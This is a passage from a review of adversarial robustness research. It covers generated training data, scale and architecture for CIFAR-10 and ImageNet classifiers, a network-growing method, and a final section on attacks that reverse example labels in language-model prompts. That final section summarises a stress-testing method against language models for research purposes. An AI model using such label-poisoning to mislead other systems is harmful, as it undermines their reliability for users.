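The last network is 7 points more robust than the first, almost as large a difference as the 7.6 points between ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet 70-16 trained on the same data. The last two rows suggest that better images can help more than additional images. Wide ResNet 28-10, with a seventh of the larger network's parameters, also reached 67.3% when trained on the better images, more than the larger network reached with the 100 million older images.

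A ranking by parameter count alone leaves out other differences in how the networks were trained. The largest networks are usually also trained for the longest, on the most images and with the newest image generators, because groups that can afford one of these can usually afford the others.

Wu, Song and colleagues separate size from training time in their own experiments on vision transformers. All the networks in this comparison used 50 million generated images:

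| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 71.3% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 72.2% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 72.5% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 75.0% |

The larger transformer takes about 3.3 times as long per training step. Training it for 2,000 epochs therefore takes slightly longer than training the smaller one for 6,000, yet the smaller one was 0.3 points more robust. Combining the larger model with longer training helped most, but took about 16 times as much training time as the first row.

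Architecture also affected robustness. With the same generated images and number of epochs, ViT-B/2 was 0.6 points more robust than Wide ResNet 70-16, with a third of the parameters and just over half the compute per image. The transformer's performance depended partly on the optimiser. Its ordinary accuracy was 94.4% with an optimiser called Lion, but only 75.1% with the usual optimiser for Wide ResNets. Lion barely changed the results for Wide ResNet 28-10, so the choice of optimiser doesn't explain why Wide ResNet 70-16 did worse.

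The transformers depended heavily on generated images. When ViT-B/2 trained for 1,000 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, its accuracy under a 40-step attack was 56.9%. With generated images alone it was 73.6%, and with the best mixture, which was 90% generated, it was 73.8%. Extra capacity is therefore of limited use if a network trains repeatedly on the same 50,000 images, which fits both the theory on sample size and the experiments on robust overfitting.

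*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal. This improved ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 tests, which used between zero and 50 million generated images, more images remained important even with the additional signal.

### The best results so far

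On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy at the usual radius is about 75%. The transformer ViT-L/2 reached 75.0% under AutoAttack in 2025, with 95.8% ordinary accuracy. RobustBench did not list it in April 2026, when the network by Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first there with 73.7%.

MeanSparse, a modified version of that network, adds a step after training that suppresses small variations in the network's features. It scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to this step lowered the figure to 73.1%, so the modification has not been shown to improve robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still ranks MeanSparse as the most robust network on CIFAR-10 because it compares networks only by their AutoAttack scores.

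For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with a network of one billion parameters trained on one billion images. The network was also about 13 to 14 points more robust to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks than earlier networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Both the network and its training set were far larger than is typical for ImageNet, so we cannot tell from this result which mattered more. The ImageNet test commonly uses a radius of 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10, so the two records are not directly comparable. Higher results may exist for both image sets, because public rankings depend on submissions. When Bunzel examined the CIFAR-10 entries in July 2026, the latest was from 2024.

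Robust networks are still less accurate on unperturbed images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison averaged 93.7% on these images, while the best ordinary network reached 99.5%. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 77.9% and 91.0%. Some of this difference comes from newer architectures and additional data. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet network with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related architecture, the robust networks were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

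### Growing a network during training

A network's robustness may also depend on when its capacity is added. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a ResNet-18 whose eight blocks have a quarter of their usual internal width, and widens one block at a time during adversarial training. The new channels start with outgoing weights of zero, so adding them does not change the network's outputs. To choose which block to widen, the method estimates how many independent directions each block's output uses on attacked images, divides this by the block's current internal width, and picks the block with the highest ratio.

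GRAPE also includes a stabilising penalty that discourages solutions whose loss rises sharply when the weights change. Ye and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10. All five networks need almost the same compute to classify an image:

| Training method | Parameters relative to ResNet-18 | Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 100% | 51.7% |
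| Guided growth only | 75% | 53.3% |
| Stabilising penalty only | 100% | 56.1% |
| Penalty and growth in a fixed order | 100% | 56.5% |
| Penalty and guided growth (GRAPE) | 79% | 56.9% |

GRAPE gains 5.2 points over plain adversarial training, of which the penalty alone accounts for 4.4. Growing the network to its standard shape adds 0.5 points, and choosing which blocks to widen adds another 0.4 with fewer parameters. These last two gains are small enough that they could come from chance variation between training runs. The 20-step attack is weaker than AutoAttack, so these figures can't be compared with those on RobustBench. The safest conclusion is that removing a fifth of a network's parameters need not make it less robust, if the right ones remain.

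### Capacity and learning from a prompt

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, ask whether capacity protects language models when they learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Their theorem concerns a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention. Each task is a linear regression with $d$ input values, and the attacker changes the distribution of tasks instead of perturbing a single input. If the attacker can shift this distribution by a distance $t$, the worst expected error exceeds the ordinary error by at most about

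$$C_1t\sqrt{\frac dm}+C_2\frac{t^2}{\sqrt N},$$

where $m$ is the width of an attention head and $N$ is now the number of examples in the prompt. While the first term dominates, four times as much width allows a shift twice as large for the same added error. The second term does not depend on $m$, so the guaranteed shift stops growing once the heads are wide enough.

In simulations with artificial regression tasks, the tolerable shift grew like $m^{0.45}$ for widths $m$ from 4 to 1,024, close to the predicted square root. The researchers used a different attack on 21 real language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They reversed the labels of some examples in the prompt and recorded the largest share they could reverse with accuracy still above 70%.

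In one family of models given eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, however, the 3-billion model tolerated slightly more than the 7-billion one (0.60 versus 0.57). Zhang, Zhang and Liu attribute this to the smaller model having more layers, but in another family, a model with 24 layers tolerated less than one with 12.

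A high tolerance for wrong labels is also an ambiguous sign of robustness. When more than half the labels are reversed, the examples support the opposite rule, so a model that learned only from them should give mostly wrong answers. A model that stays above 70% must be relying on what it had learned about the task in earlier training. The larger models may therefore have done well because the prompt influenced them less, rather than because they learned robustly from it.
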